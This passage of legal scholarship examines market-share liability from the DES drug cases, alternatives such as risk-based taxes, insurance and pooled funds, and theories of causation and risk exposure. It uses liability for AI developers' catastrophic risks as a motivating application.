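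Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes a more developed argument about fairness, which he calls enterprise liability. (The Iowa justices used the same phrase for a different doctrine, which applies to a few companies that jointly control safety in their industry.) Keating thinks that an enterprise that regularly exposes people to danger should pay for the accidents that regularly follow, even if it took reasonable care. The enterprise can then spread the cost among its owners, customers and others who gain from the activity, instead of leaving it all to a few unlucky people. A $1 million loss can ruin a family, but a million customers could cover it by paying $1 each.

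Workers' compensation applies something like this principle, and few people are now shocked that an employer pays for a factory accident that nobody could have prevented. But that accident happened in the employer's own factory. To charge Upjohn for an injury that another company's pills caused, we would have to treat all the DES makers as a single enterprise. That is plausible if we think of DES as one dangerous product with many sellers, but much less plausible for AI developers, which make different products with different safeguards.

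George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), looked at the risks people impose on each other instead of at who profits. Drivers on the same road endanger one another about equally, so none of them has a complaint about the ordinary risks of traffic. A pilot endangers people on the ground far more than they endanger him. Fletcher called this a non-reciprocal risk and argued that if the plane crashes into a house, the pilot should pay for the damage even if he flew carefully. If two planes collide in the air, the pilots endangered each other about equally, so one should recover from the other only by showing fault.

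Most people do nothing that endangers an AI developer, so the risk of an AI catastrophe seems one-sided, like the risk from the plane. Trout applies the same reasoning in arguing that developers should be strictly liable for AI disasters. But Fletcher's principle concerns injuries that the risk caused, so the homeowner can recover from the pilot who hit the house but not from the other pilots who flew over it. Fletcher gives a reason to drop the requirement of fault, whereas market-share liability drops the requirement to prove causation. His comparison of risks could support an argument for taxing the other pilots, but that argument would need a further reason to make them pay before they have caused any damage.

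### A tax equal to the expected harm

Economists offer a reason of this kind for a Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou. The tax equals the harm an activity is expected to impose on other people, so that whoever decides on the activity takes that harm into account.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a new model, and there is a 1% chance that the model will do $50 billion of damage to others. The expected harm is $500 million, so releasing the model would, on average, leave society as a whole $200 million worse off. A developer that expected to pay for none of the damage would still release it, but a $500 million tax on the release would make it unprofitable.

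Now suppose that $100 million of safeguards would reduce the risk to 0.2%. The expected harm, and therefore the tax, would fall to $100 million. The developer could spend $100 million on the safeguards, pay $100 million in tax and keep $100 million, so it would have a reason to release the safer version. The government would also collect the tax before any harm occurs, from a company that could perhaps pay $100 million but could never pay for the full $50 billion of harm.

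Market-share liability would work badly here. Suppose five developers of equal size each pay a fifth of any damage, and all of them can afford to. If one developer spends $100 million on the safeguards, the expected damage still falls by $400 million, but that developer saves only $80 million, less than it spent. The other four get the rest of the benefit without paying for it.

This problem was smaller for DES, because a company that sold half as many of the identical pills would have paid about half as much. Where products differ, the economic argument supports a charge based on each company's own risk. Wisconsin's risk-contribution rule comes closer to that, though a company there still pays only if someone is injured. An annual risk charge comes closer still.

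Such a charge requires somebody to estimate the 1% and the $50 billion, and there have been too few AI disasters to calculate either from experience. Trout proposes that insurers make these estimates. Under his scheme, developers would be strictly liable for AI disasters up to a cap and would have to buy insurance. Insurers would have to work out how a disaster might happen, and developers would pay a known premium now instead of an uncertain bill later. That premium would be much like a risk charge, but the developer would get insurance in return, and the insurance would cover disasters caused by the developer's own systems, not a rival's.

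### Lawful conduct and higher prices

A defender who relies on the economic argument can no longer say that the companies deserve to pay because they were careless. In the example, the developer that installed the safeguards still owes $100 million for the remaining danger, even if no reasonable company would have done more. Charging for a lawful and careful release may seem unfair, since we all put other people at some risk every day, by driving or lighting a stove, without being charged for it.

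Fletcher distinguishes the ordinary risks that drivers accept from one another from the danger created by someone who exposes others to much more risk than they expose him to. A legislature could reasonably charge for that extra danger without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But this argument can't justify *Hymowitz* as it stands, because the New York judges charged companies for being culpable. The tax argument would apply equally to a company that had tested its drug with great care, and would justify charging it even when nobody had been hurt.

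Another objection is that companies will pass the cost on to their customers. Someone who uses an AI model to plan meals would then pay more because other people might use it to attack a power grid. Keating considers spreading the cost part of the purpose. Page likewise compares a price that covers compensation to an insurance premium, since each buyer pays slightly more so that the few who are injured receive something. Higher prices also need not weaken a developer's reason to be careful, because if the tax depends on risk, a company with a safer model pays less and can charge less than its rivals.

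That defense works better for an annual levy than for the DES judgments. By the time of *Sindell*, it was too late for the companies to raise the price of pills they had sold in the 1950s. Their current shareholders, their insurers or people buying other drugs must have paid instead, and many of them had never gained anything from DES. A charge that a company pays while it is running the risk is more likely to fall on those who benefit from it.

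### The accusation that comes with damages

The objection about blame is harder to answer. Nobody accuses a person who pays fuel tax of wrongdoing. When a court orders a company to pay damages to a woman, it tells both of them that the company wronged her. If the witnesses described Upjohn's perles and Mrs Tigue's white tablet correctly, Upjohn did not injure Mrs Tigue's daughter. It may still be fair for Upjohn to contribute to the daughter's medical bills, but the accusation would still be false.

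The accusation also matters to victims. Mindy Hymowitz wanted someone to be held responsible, and a cheque from a public fund would not have held anyone responsible. But a judgment against a company that certainly did not injure her only appears to do so.

Someone might therefore think it fair to make the drug companies pay and still object to a court calling the payment damages. Goldberg and Zipursky come close to this position in discussing a proposal to make gun manufacturers pay shooting victims a proportion of their losses without proof that the manufacturer's carelessness led to a particular shooting. They say they do not know whether the plan is good policy. They object that its supporters present it as a small step within negligence law, when it would replace a basic part of that law. They want judges to evaluate it "for what it is". In their view, causation is part of what separates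 tort law from public regulation and redistribution.

This complaint about disguise matters in practice. People who propose a tax normally have to explain why they chose this group to pay, how they set the rate and what they will do with the money. A judge who says she is only applying the law of damages can avoid these questions. The Iowa justices wanted a legislature to answer nearly the same ones.

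The objection that market-share liability is a disguised tax does not apply equally to the two leading cases. In *Sindell*, the majority said that each company would pay roughly for the harm it had done. According to Geistfeld, courts that adopt market-share liability believe they are keeping to the principle of causation, so if the rule is a disguised tax, the judges did not disguise it on purpose. In *Hymowitz*, the majority conceded that there was no logical link between liability and causation in a single case. The New York rule is more like a tax than the Californian one, and the court was more open about it. The general trend was no secret either, since Schuck (1988), a Yale law professor, wrote that courts had moved from corrective justice to the public control of large-scale activities.

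The New York court's candour did not solve every problem, because the court still entered judgments for particular women against particular companies. A legislature could have raised the same money by taxing the DES makers to pay for a compensation fund, without declaring that Upjohn had wronged Mrs Tigue's daughter. Anyone who still calls these payments damages has to argue that the companies did wrong each plaintiff, perhaps as members of a group.

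## Can proof against a group of firms replace proof against each one?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks it can. In his view, a DES daughter like Judith Sindell proves causation by the ordinary standard against the drug companies as a group, though not against any one of them. He calls this evidential grouping. If he is right, judges who accept market-share liability have kept the causation requirement, and the companies' payments are damages. He begins with the widely accepted *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two careless hunters.

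### The third hunter

Suppose three hunters had fired at Charles Summers instead of two. He could prove that one of them hit him, but the chance that it was any particular hunter would be only one in three. A court following *Summers* would shift the burden of proof to the hunters. The first hunter could meet that burden by showing a two-thirds chance that one of the other two hit Summers, since that makes it more likely than not that he didn't. He would not be liable. The other two could make the same argument, so Summers would recover nothing even though one of the three certainly shot him.

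The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, plainly does not want this outcome, since its version of the rule covers "two or more" wrongdoers. Under its third Restatement, a hunter can clear himself by showing why he was not the cause or which of the others was, but not by citing the odds. The drafters do not explain why the odds are not enough, saying only that careless defendants, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the risk of a mistake. As Geistfeld points out, that reasoning would also apply to a single careless defendant with a 10% chance of having caused an injury, and courts do not ordinarily make such a defendant prove that he did not cause it.

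### Fires, a leg and a set of brakes

Geistfeld looks for the missing explanation in other cases where each defendant can blame someone else. In one, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have destroyed it alone, so each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned without his fire. Courts reject this defense, which would leave the owner unable to recover from either person, and hold both liable.

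Courts generally treat accidents that are years apart the same way. If a careless driver disables a man's leg for life and someone else later shoots him in that leg, forcing surgeons to amputate it, the driver cannot argue that the man would have lost the use of the leg anyway. Suppose instead that one person fails to repair a car's brakes, and another drives the car into a pedestrian without touching the brake pedal. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the accident on its own, but Geistfeld thinks both people should clearly pay.

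In all these cases the victim can prove that wrongful conduct injured her, and a defence open to every defendant would leave her with nobody to sue. According to Geistfeld's principle, she must show that each of the following is more likely than not:

1. Each defendant may have wrongfully caused her harm.
2. At least one of them did cause it.
3. Each would be liable to her if it turned out to be a cause.

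After that, a defendant cannot avoid liability by pointing to the others' wrongful conduct if the same defence would clear them all, but it can still do so by proving that it did nothing wrong or could not have caused the harm.

The third condition matters when the law protects some of the suspects. Geistfeld imagines a woman who contracted AIDS either from a partner who hid his infection or from contaminated blood that several companies sold. She can group all of them, even though concealing an illness and selling contaminated blood are very different acts. But if a statute shields blood suppliers from lawsuits, she cannot include them in the group. She then has a case only against the partner, and she loses if the chance that he infected her is 50% or less.

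### Why bar the defence?

Geistfeld's main argument is that the defence is inconsistent. When all three hunters use it, they in effect deny that any of them shot Summers, although none has rebutted his proof that one of them did.

It is consistent to say that each of the three hunters probably did not shoot Summers and that one of them did, just as each ticket in a three-ticket raffle will probably lose although one will certainly win. The contradiction appears only when a court treats what is probable as settled, as courts do. After finding that one of the hunters shot Summers, the court would then find, for each hunter, that he did not.

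That is a good reason to reject the defence once the burden of proof has shifted, but a weaker reason to shift the burden in the first place. Under the ordinary rule, the court would find only that Summers had not proved his case against either man, which is consistent with one of them having shot him.

Geistfeld also argues that courts distrust bare statistics about what happened on a single occasion. If a bus hits someone and 51% of the buses on that road belong to one company, the victim cannot win by proving only that figure. He thinks the hunters should not be able to win on bare odds either. But *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts do base liability on statistics when the harm comes from a toxic substance. Geistfeld explains that no better evidence is reasonably available in those cases. There is no better evidence about the three hunters either,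 so this argument does not help him much.

Sending Summers away with nothing would still be unjust. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross argues that giving up whenever the evidence cannot show which member of a group harmed someone can seriously wrong the victim. The Supreme Court of Canada thinks that corrective justice itself requires liability here. In a passage reproduced in Slaw's *Clements’ Conundrums (Coda)*, it says that a defendant in this position must not escape by "pointing the finger at another wrongdoer".

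Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher, and Benjamin Zipursky, who also helped to develop civil recourse theory, argue in their chapter of a 2001 collection by Postema, Keating and colleagues that any rule of proof will sometimes produce an unjust result. They say a party who would have gained from that injustice has no right to complain when a court prevents it, because nobody has a right to rules that favour him. That seems correct for the hunter whose shot hit the victim, but the other two would not be gaining from an injustice, since they did not hit anyone.

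But somebody has to bear the loss, and Geistfeld notes that tort law treats charging a defendant who did not cause the harm and denying payment to a victim who deserves it as equally bad mistakes. If Summers lost $90,000 and the three hunters split it, $60,000 falls on two careless men who missed. If Summers loses his case, the whole $90,000 falls on a man who did nothing wrong. However many hunters there are, those who missed pay less than $90,000 in total, because the one who hit him always pays a share.

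### What each member of the group owes

Grouping defendants to prove causation does not make them responsible for one another. Unlike a conspirator, who is liable for what the other conspirators do, a DES maker is not liable for another maker's sales. Geistfeld concludes that each company should owe only in proportion to the risk it contributed, because it is in the group only because of that risk.

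Suppose a woman who lost $1 million sues six companies, each with 10% of the market. There is a 60% chance that one of the six made her mother's pills, so she has proved causation against them as a group. If they had to cover her whole loss, each would pay about $167,000, despite only a 10% chance that its pills injured her. Geistfeld would charge each $100,000, and she would recover $600,000. If she could sue every company that might have made the pills, she would recover the full $1 million. He therefore sees *Summers* and *Sindell* as applying the same principle, *Summers* to a complete group and *Sindell* to an incomplete one.

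This reading works only if a "substantial" share of the market in *Sindell* means more than half. The California judges never said so, although they later held that 10% was too little. The principle also does not extend to *Hymowitz*, as Geistfeld accepts, because a company that cannot have injured the plaintiff fails the first condition. Iowa's supreme court endorsed a grouping rule in an asbestos case in 1994, eight years after it refused to adopt market-share liability in *Mulcahy*. Geistfeld thinks the two decisions are inconsistent.

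Each firm's share of the damages need not be based on sales figures. Once a victim has proved her case against the group, how much each firm owes is a question about the amount of damages, and courts accept rougher evidence on such questions. Geistfeld compares this to the case of a law student permanently disabled in an accident. Nobody can prove what she would have earned thirty years later, but a court will estimate it because the person who injured her made the estimate necessary. Similarly, a court could estimate how much risk each firm created, even if their products were different.

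### Is the grouping arbitrary?

An older version of the rule, from a well-known treatise, counts each person's conduct as a cause if their combined conduct was necessary for the harm and nobody's was necessary alone. Two specialists in causation have criticized this version. Green (2006), in *The Intersection of Factual Causation and Damages*, objects that it would count anyone's conduct as a cause. If we paired one of the hunters in *Summers* with a careless hunter on the far side of the county who hit nothing, it would still be true that the victim would have been safe without the pair's conduct.

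Richard Wright gives an example in which one man poisons a woman's tea, a second shoots her dead before she drinks it, and a third is climbing Mount Everest. Neither the poison nor the shot was necessary for her death, because either would have killed her without the other. She would have lived if none of the three men had done what he did, so the treatise's rule makes the mountaineer a cause of her death.

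Geistfeld answers that his three conditions exclude these people. The mountaineer did nothing wrong and could not have harmed her. The poisoner did wrong, but she died before drinking the tea, so he could not have caused her death. Only the gunman is left. The conditions also exclude Green's distant hunter, whose shot could not have reached the victim. Grouping is for suspects whom the evidence does not distinguish, and on these examples Geistfeld's argument is the stronger one.

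The results can still be arbitrary when the group is incomplete. If the woman in the earlier example sues five companies with 10% of the market each, the chance that one of them made the pills is exactly 50%, and she gets nothing. If she adds a sixth, each of the original five owes her $100,000, even though nothing about those five has changed. Any threshold produces sharp jumps, but when a single defendant goes from paying nothing at 49% to paying everything at 51%, the evidence about that defendant has changed.

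A more serious problem is that most of Geistfeld's comparisons involve people who all contributed to the harm. Both fires were burning when they reached the house. Wright's test counts each fire as a cause without grouping them, because each was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to burn the house down. (Geistfeld points out that this test does not work for the brakes.) In *Summers*, by contrast, one of the two hunters missed. Geistfeld acknowledges that before *Summers*, courts had grouped only defendants whose conduct was either necessary or sufficient for the harm. He justifies grouping the hunters by arguing that they together created the uncertainty about who hit Summers, and so must share responsibility for it.

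### Weinrib on the hunters

Weinrib also thinks the uncertainty matters, but he rejects grouping because it does not link one defendant to one plaintiff. He still agrees that both hunters should pay, and he explains why in *Causal Uncertainty* (2016), using *Cook v. Lewis*, a hunting case the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1951.

The majority in that case held that both hunters were liable if both had fired carelessly toward the victim. Justice Rand went further, reasoning that by firing at almost the same moment, the hunters had destroyed the victim's ability to prove who shot him, and that this was itself a wrong. On that view, even a hunter who had aimed safely might have to pay. Weinrib admires the idea but calls it fanciful, because every hunter would have to foresee that someone nearby might carelessly shoot a stranger, and space out his own shots so that a court could later determine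 who was responsible.

Weinrib keeps Rand's interest in the victim's remedy but not the separate wrong. His argument has four steps.

1. A person has a right that others not wrongfully injure his body. When someone does, that right does not disappear. It continues as a right to compensation from the injurer.
2. Both hunters endangered this right when they fired carelessly in his direction.
3. One shot injured his body. The other made it impossible to tell who had injured him, and so kept him from the compensation that had taken the place of his uninjured body.
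4. Each hunter, whichever shot he fired, therefore damaged the same right by the same careless act, and owes the victim for it.

Each hunter is liable for the whole harm, regardless of how many hunters there were or how likely each was to have caused it. If one hunter fired five times and another fired once, each is still liable for the full amount.

The argument works only if the victim certainly suffered a wrong, every defendant was careless toward him in particular, and his injury was what made their conduct careless. It would rarely help a DES daughter who could not name the pharmacy, because many DES makers never endangered a given plaintiff.

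Sandy Steel, reviewing the debate in the online journal Jotwell, says that this solution depends on a controversial merging of two rights. Blinding a man and making his lawsuit harder to win seem to be different injuries, and Canadian law treats them differently in other settings. Weinrib reports that a nurse is not liable merely for keeping notes so poor that no one can tell whether bad treatment killed a patient. Weinrib would reply that the nurse, unlike the hunters, never carelessly endangered the patient's body.

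The third step is also somewhat circular. As Weinrib acknowledges, the hunter who missed prevents compensation only if the law has no special rule for such cases. Once courts adopt Weinrib's rule, the victim is compensated despite the miss. Weinrib could answer that a remedy does not erase the wrong that called for it, which is true of a broken window. But here the supposed damage is the loss of the remedy, so providing the remedy removes the damage.

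Emmanuel Voyiakis, whose article Steel reviews in Jotwell, avoids this difficulty by asking what choices each person had. Hunters in the same party can plan their hunt and could agree to use different bullets. Because they had that opportunity, he thinks it is fair for them to bear the uncertainty. Hunters from separate parties had no such opportunity, so Voyiakis would not hold them liable. Weinrib would treat both cases alike. Steel doubts that an opportunity to leave a victim unable to prove his case has enough moral value to settle who bears the burden of proof.

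### A company that must have injured someone

Ripstein and Zipursky offer an argument that suits DES much better than hunting. If DES injured a thousand women, a company with 10% of the market cannot seriously deny that it injured some of them, probably about a hundred. But in each lawsuit it can say that it probably did not make that woman's pills, and if courts accept this, it wins all thousand cases.

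As Geistfeld reports their argument, such a company is trying to "concede and deny" its liability by admitting that it owes damages to members of the group of victims while denying that it owes them to anyone. They think the California judges in effect stopped the companies from taking both positions. The market-share formula keeps each company's total bill roughly in line with the harm it did.

This comes closer than evidential grouping to meeting Weinrib's demand for a completed wrong. Every company that pays has wrongfully injured somebody, and every woman who receives money is the victim of a company in the same industry. If all the makers are solvent and before the court, each woman recovers her full loss and each company pays about what it owes. Only the match between particular companies and particular women is missing, and nobody can establish it. Wright defends market-share liability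 in similar terms, as a second-best rule for when courts cannot determine who injured whom.

Weinrib would not accept this, because owing money to one woman is not a reason to pay another. He has a point about the logic. A company can say of each of a thousand women that it probably did not harm her, without contradicting itself, even if it did harm some of them. But the company cannot reasonably object to its total bill, which is about what it would have paid if the records had survived. Its complaint is that the money is going to the wrong women, and its own victims are better placed to make that complaint.

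The argument does not cover *Summers*. The hunter who missed injured nobody, so he can deny liability without admitting that he injured someone else. Weinrib attributes a different defence of that case to Ripstein and Zipursky, which is that the odds are even with two hunters, and shifting the burden of proof only changes who wins when the odds are even. This defence cannot help the victim if there are three hunters. As Weinrib objects, it would be odd to withdraw the rule just when another careless shooter has made the victim's problem worse.

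### How many victims does it take?

Ripstein and Zipursky rely on the factual claims that a company has certainly injured someone and that its payments roughly match the harm it did. Both claims depend on the number of victims.

Suppose there are N injuries of equal size, and a company with market share s has a probability s of having caused each one, independently of the rest. The number it caused then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a weighted coin, with an average of sN. Under market-share liability the company pays a fraction s of every loss, which adds up to the cost of sN injuries, however many it caused.

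The chance that the company caused none is (1 − s)^N. The actual number typically differs from the average, sN, by about one standard deviation, √(Ns(1 − s)). Dividing this by sN gives the relative spread, √((1 − s)/(sN)), which measures the likely gap between the harm a company did and what it pays, as a fraction of what it pays. The table gives the results for a company with 10% of the market.

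| Injuries (N) | Injuries the company pays for | Chance that it caused none | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 300% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Negligible | 9.5% |

In *Proportional Liability*, Fischer (1993) describes ten people who each carelessly leave a land mine in the same road. One mine kills a driver, a loss of $1 million, and nobody can tell whose mine it was. If each person pays in proportion to the probability that the mine was theirs, each owes $100,000. The person whose mine exploded pays for a tenth of the harm he did, and the other nine pay for a death they did not cause.

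The theories give different answers. Geistfeld's principle supports the ten payments of $100,000. On Weinrib's reasoning, the driver's family could collect the full $1 million from any of the ten, because each of them endangered this driver. Ripstein and Zipursky's argument supports no payment, because nine of the ten injured no one and each is probably one of the nine. Fischer separately worries about deterrence. If ninety more people leave mines in the road, each owes only $10,000, although leaving a mine there is just as careless as before.

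As the number of victims grows, we can be confident that a company injured someone long before its payments closely match the harm it caused. A company with 10% of the market is 95% certain to have caused at least one injury once there are 29 injuries in total, but it takes about 900 to bring the relative spread in the number it caused down to 10%. For smaller companies, both thresholds depend on the company's expected number of injuries, sN. That number must reach about three before we can be 95% sure that the company harmed anyone, and about a hundred before its payments are likely to be within 10% or so of the harm.

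Many DES makers were very small. By Sindell's account, six or seven companies had 90% of the market, which leaves about 10% for more than 190 others, or roughly 0.05% each. About 500 injured women had suits pending in New York when the court decided *Hymowitz*. With that many victims, a company with a 0.05% share had a 78% chance of having injured none of them. We could be 95% sure that it had injured at least one only if there were about 6,000 victims. Ripstein and Zipursky describe the large companies. A small maker could say without contradiction that it had probably never hurt anyone, although its bill would also be small.

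The calculation also assumes that the injuries are independent. If 1,000 injuries came from ten bad batches of 100, each from a single maker, the results would match the row for ten injuries. A company with 10% of the market would have a 35% chance of having caused none of the injuries, and would still pay for 100 of them. Unequal losses have a similar effect. If one victim's loss is as large as the other 999 combined, the relative spread is about 150%, the same as for four equal injuries.

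Having more victims does not help if market share is the wrong measure. Suppose a company with 10% of sales makes pills twice as dangerous as everyone else's. It will cause about 18% of the injuries but pay for only 10%, whether there are a thousand victims or a million. Geistfeld would use each company's share of the risk instead of its share of sales, but then someone must be able to measure the risk.

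## Is creating a risk itself a wrong that calls for payment?

A small DES maker could truthfully say that it had probably never hurt anyone, but it couldn't deny selling a drug that put people in danger. Some legal theorists think it should pay for that alone, without proof that it injured a particular plaintiff, either by itself or as one of a group. They argue that carelessly endangering people is already a wrong, and that whether an injury follows is largely a matter of luck.

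### The argument from luck

The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995). Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, each look away from the road at a sale in a shoe shop. The traffic ahead of Fortune is moving smoothly, and after a few seconds he looks back and drives on. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed down, and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who breaks his back and will permanently need a wheelchair. If Hurt's losses come to $5 million, Fate owes him the full amount and Fortune owes nothing, although they were equally careless.

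Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, turn this complaint into a general "fairness test", which a legal system fails if luck alone makes it treat similar people differently. In their example, David normally drives carefully but speeds one morning and blinds a woman. Emmanuel speeds recklessly every day and would have crashed that same morning if a bird had not made another driver swerve. David owes enormous damages, while Emmanuel pays nothing, and neither does Francie, who never drives carelessly.

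They apply the same test to three victims, none of whom was at fault. Amy can recover her losses from David. Another careless driver blinded Bill, who recovers only a fraction of his losses because that driver had the minimum insurance and no other assets. Carol lost her sight to meningitis and may have to rely on public benefits.

Liability insurance already removes some of this luck, as Waldron recognises. If Fate and Fortune are both insured, both pay premiums, and Fate's insurer pays Hurt up to the policy limit. The argument is therefore weaker against accident law in practice than against the bare rule that the injurer pays.

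It also has trouble with deliberate risks. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which is how a person's deliberate gambles turn out, and brute luck, which is all other luck. Egalitarians usually want to cancel only brute luck. Fate's glance at a shop window was hardly a deliberate gamble, but a company that knowingly sells an untested drug is gambling. If the gamble fails and the company has to pay a great deal, it can't easily complain of brute luck, though the people who took the drug without knowing of the danger can.

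In *Legal Luck*, Herstein defines legal luck as any case in which a person's legal rights or liabilities depend on facts outside his control. This covers much more than whether a careless driver hits someone. In *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2007) point out that a driver may be lucky or unlucky in how skilled he is, or may hit someone with an unusually fragile skull. Even the risk that Fortune created depended on how many motorcyclists happened to be nearby. Charging for risk would remove only the luck of the outcome. The remaining luck is no reason to keep the luck of the outcome, but it means that charging for risk isn't enough to satisfy the fairness test.

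The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson resisted the argument more directly. In *The Decline of Cause* (1987), a lecture at Georgetown, she rejected, in its absolute form, the view of "moral sophisticates" that an act's outcome makes no difference to how we should judge it. She had discussed the hunters in *Summers v. Tice* in an earlier paper. According to *Causation and Liability*, a reply to that paper, Thomson thought that if new evidence showed the pellet came from Tice's gun, fairness would require Tice alone to pay, even if the other hunter deserved just as much blame.

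Thomson's example separates how much blame someone deserves from what he owes. The two hunters may be equally blameworthy, but only Tice put out Summers's eye. When everyone knows whose pellet it was, few people would accept that it makes no difference. Thomson's objection therefore defeats the claim that equally careless people must owe equal compensation. It doesn't show that the careless hunter who missed should go unpunished, since the state could fine both men and still make only Tice compensate Summers.

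### Is a risk a loss?

If the hunter who missed pays a fine, the money goes to the state. Christopher Schroeder, an American law professor, argued in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990) that corrective justice itself supports liability for raising a risk, so the hunter could owe something to the person he endangered. On this view, Fortune wronged the people near his car when he looked away. The claim has a wrongdoer and identifiable victims, the two parties Weinrib requires, and lacks only the completed wrong.

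Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, also challenge the rule that negligence requires harm, treating negligence as a wrong between two people. (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen Perry, the critic of Coleman's annulment theory.)

Even if Fortune wronged those people, it doesn't follow that he owes them money. A wrong can call for an apology, a punishment or a token award. Simons reports that Coleman similarly thought theories that base the duty to repair on the wrong alone could explain why an injurer should make amends, but not why he should compensate for a loss. To establish that Fortune owes them money, Schroeder needs to show that they lost something.

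Stephen Perry is among those who deny that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm. A pedestrian who learns the next day that a careless driver nearly hit him has the same health, income and plans as before. Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, concludes that risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarian theories nor theories of justice support making people pay for it. She discusses lawsuits over products with defects that have not yet caused any trouble, an issue on which American courts are deeply divided.

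Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, note that a would-be murderer who misses is guilty of attempted murder, but tort law has no equivalent for attempted negligence. They think an economist should find this puzzling, because a careless driver who hits nobody needs deterring as much as one who hits someone. Their civil recourse theory explains the difference, since the driver who hits nobody has injured no one who could sue. They also deny that the heightened risk is itself the injury, because they see the duty in negligence as a duty to take care not to injure people.

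The objection is convincing for a danger that has passed, but people who have swallowed or inhaled something harmful may remain in danger for decades. A healthy DES daughter might pay for regular cancer checks that she would not otherwise need, and she loses that money whether or not she ever becomes ill. The American Law Institute has been considering a rule that would let people who face a significantly increased risk of a particular serious illness recover the cost of medical monitoring without a present physical injury. Schwartz and Appel (2024) describe the rule in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* and object that injury has traditionally been essential to tort liability.

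Geistfeld (2024) notes that the courts that already allow medical monitoring claims have not been overwhelmed by them. He thinks the harder question is one of principle, because the plaintiff has suffered only a financial loss and negligence law mainly protects people from physical harm. But the defendant is still paying for a loss, the cost of the medical checks, and someone who needed no checks would have nothing to claim. Monitoring claims therefore support Schroeder's argument less than they seem to.

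Gerecke, a Canadian lawyer, defends a broader version in *Risk Exposure as Injury* (1990). He imagines a patient with an injured leg that correct treatment would have a 30% chance of saving. The doctor makes a careless mistake and she loses the leg. Under the ordinary rule she can't recover damages, because she would probably have lost it anyway. Gerecke would treat the lost chance as her injury and award her 30% of the leg's value. He thinks this keeps the causation requirement intact, since the doctor certainly caused her to lose the chance. Britain's highest court reasoned similarly in *Barker v Corus* (2006), an asbestos case, where it treated the risk of disease as the damage.

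Simons observes that if risk itself were the injury, liability would not depend on what happened later. The defendant would still owe the money after proving that he caused no harm, and the victim could not claim more by proving that he did. Gerecke's patient sues because she lost her leg. Another patient who received the same careless treatment but luckily kept his leg would have had his chances reduced too, yet hardly anyone would expect the doctor to pay him. For most people, then, the reduced chance is a way of deciding how much to pay for a lost leg when nobody can prove what caused the loss.

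### When should the money be paid?

Glen Robinson and David Rosenberg, two American law professors, turned these ideas into rules that courts could use. Fischer divides such proposals into three groups. In the first, which includes one that Robinson made in 1982 while writing about DES, the defendant pays a victim after she is injured, and the payment is a fraction of her loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. In the second, which Fischer finds in a 1984 article by Rosenberg and a 1985 article by Robinson, the defendant pays everyone exposed to the danger in advance. In the third, the defendant also pays in advance, but into an insurance fund for those who later fall ill.

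Suppose a factory carelessly exposes 1,000 people to a chemical. The chemical gives 100 of them a disease that costs each victim $100,000. Another 100 get the same disease from other sources, and doctors can't tell the two groups apart.

| Rule | Who gets money | Amount for each person | Total the factory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causation rule | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Share of the loss, paid after injury | The 200 who fall ill | $50,000 | $10 million |
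| Payment for risk, in advance | All 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Insurance fund, paid in advance | The 200 who fall ill | $50,000 | $10 million |

Under the ordinary rule, the factory owes nothing, because the chance that it caused any one case is exactly 50%. If the chemical had caused one more case, all 201 patients could recover in full, and the factory would owe $20.1 million. Each of the other rules makes it pay $10 million, which is the amount of harm it did.

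The three rules treat the people the factory exposed differently. Under advance payment, 800 people who never fall ill receive $10,000 each, while those who fall ill receive a tenth of what they lose. Under the other two rules, the money goes only to the sick, but the factory's 100 actual victims get only half of their losses, and the rest goes to people it did not injure. Fischer objects that this undercompensates the real victims even when the total is right.

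The rules also differ if the factory goes bankrupt before the cases appear. Making it pay in advance secures the money, but someone has to estimate how many cases there will be. The estimate is better if the factory pays afterwards, but by then the money may be gone.

In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996), Rosenberg concluded that deterrence, rather than corrective justice, is the strongest justification for such claims and perhaps the only plausible one. He also argued that people who did not yet know whether they would fall ill would choose to have courts decide all the claims together, since this would give them better protection at a lower cost. That may well be true, but it concerns the kind of insurance people would want and doesn't show that the factory owes anything to a particular healthy person.

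Charging for both the risk and the harm would make a defendant pay twice. Fischer imagines a motorist who drives carelessly on ten occasions, each time exposing a different pedestrian to a 10% chance of a $50,000 injury. Nine pedestrians escape and she hits the tenth. If she owes each of them $5,000 for the risk, she pays $50,000. If she must also compensate the tenth pedestrian for his injury, she pays $100,000, twice the harm she did. Subtracting the $5,000 he already received still leaves her paying $95,000. If she pays only for the risk, he bears $45,000 of his own loss. Common-law courts give the whole $50,000 to the injured man, and Fischer thinks most people prefer that.

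This objection defeats any plan to add risk payments to ordinary damages when both are meant to cover the same harm, but it doesn't rule out punishment. A drunk driver who hits someone can owe a fine as well as damages, because the fine isn't meant to compensate the victim.

### Paying into a pool

A pooled fund avoids both the double payment and the $10,000 cheques to healthy people. Careless people pay into it according to the risk they create, and injured people draw on it. Suppose 1,000 drivers each look away for a moment, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury. On average, one of them will hurt someone. If each driver pays $5,000, the fund has $5 million for Mr Hurt, and Fate and Fortune have paid the same amount.

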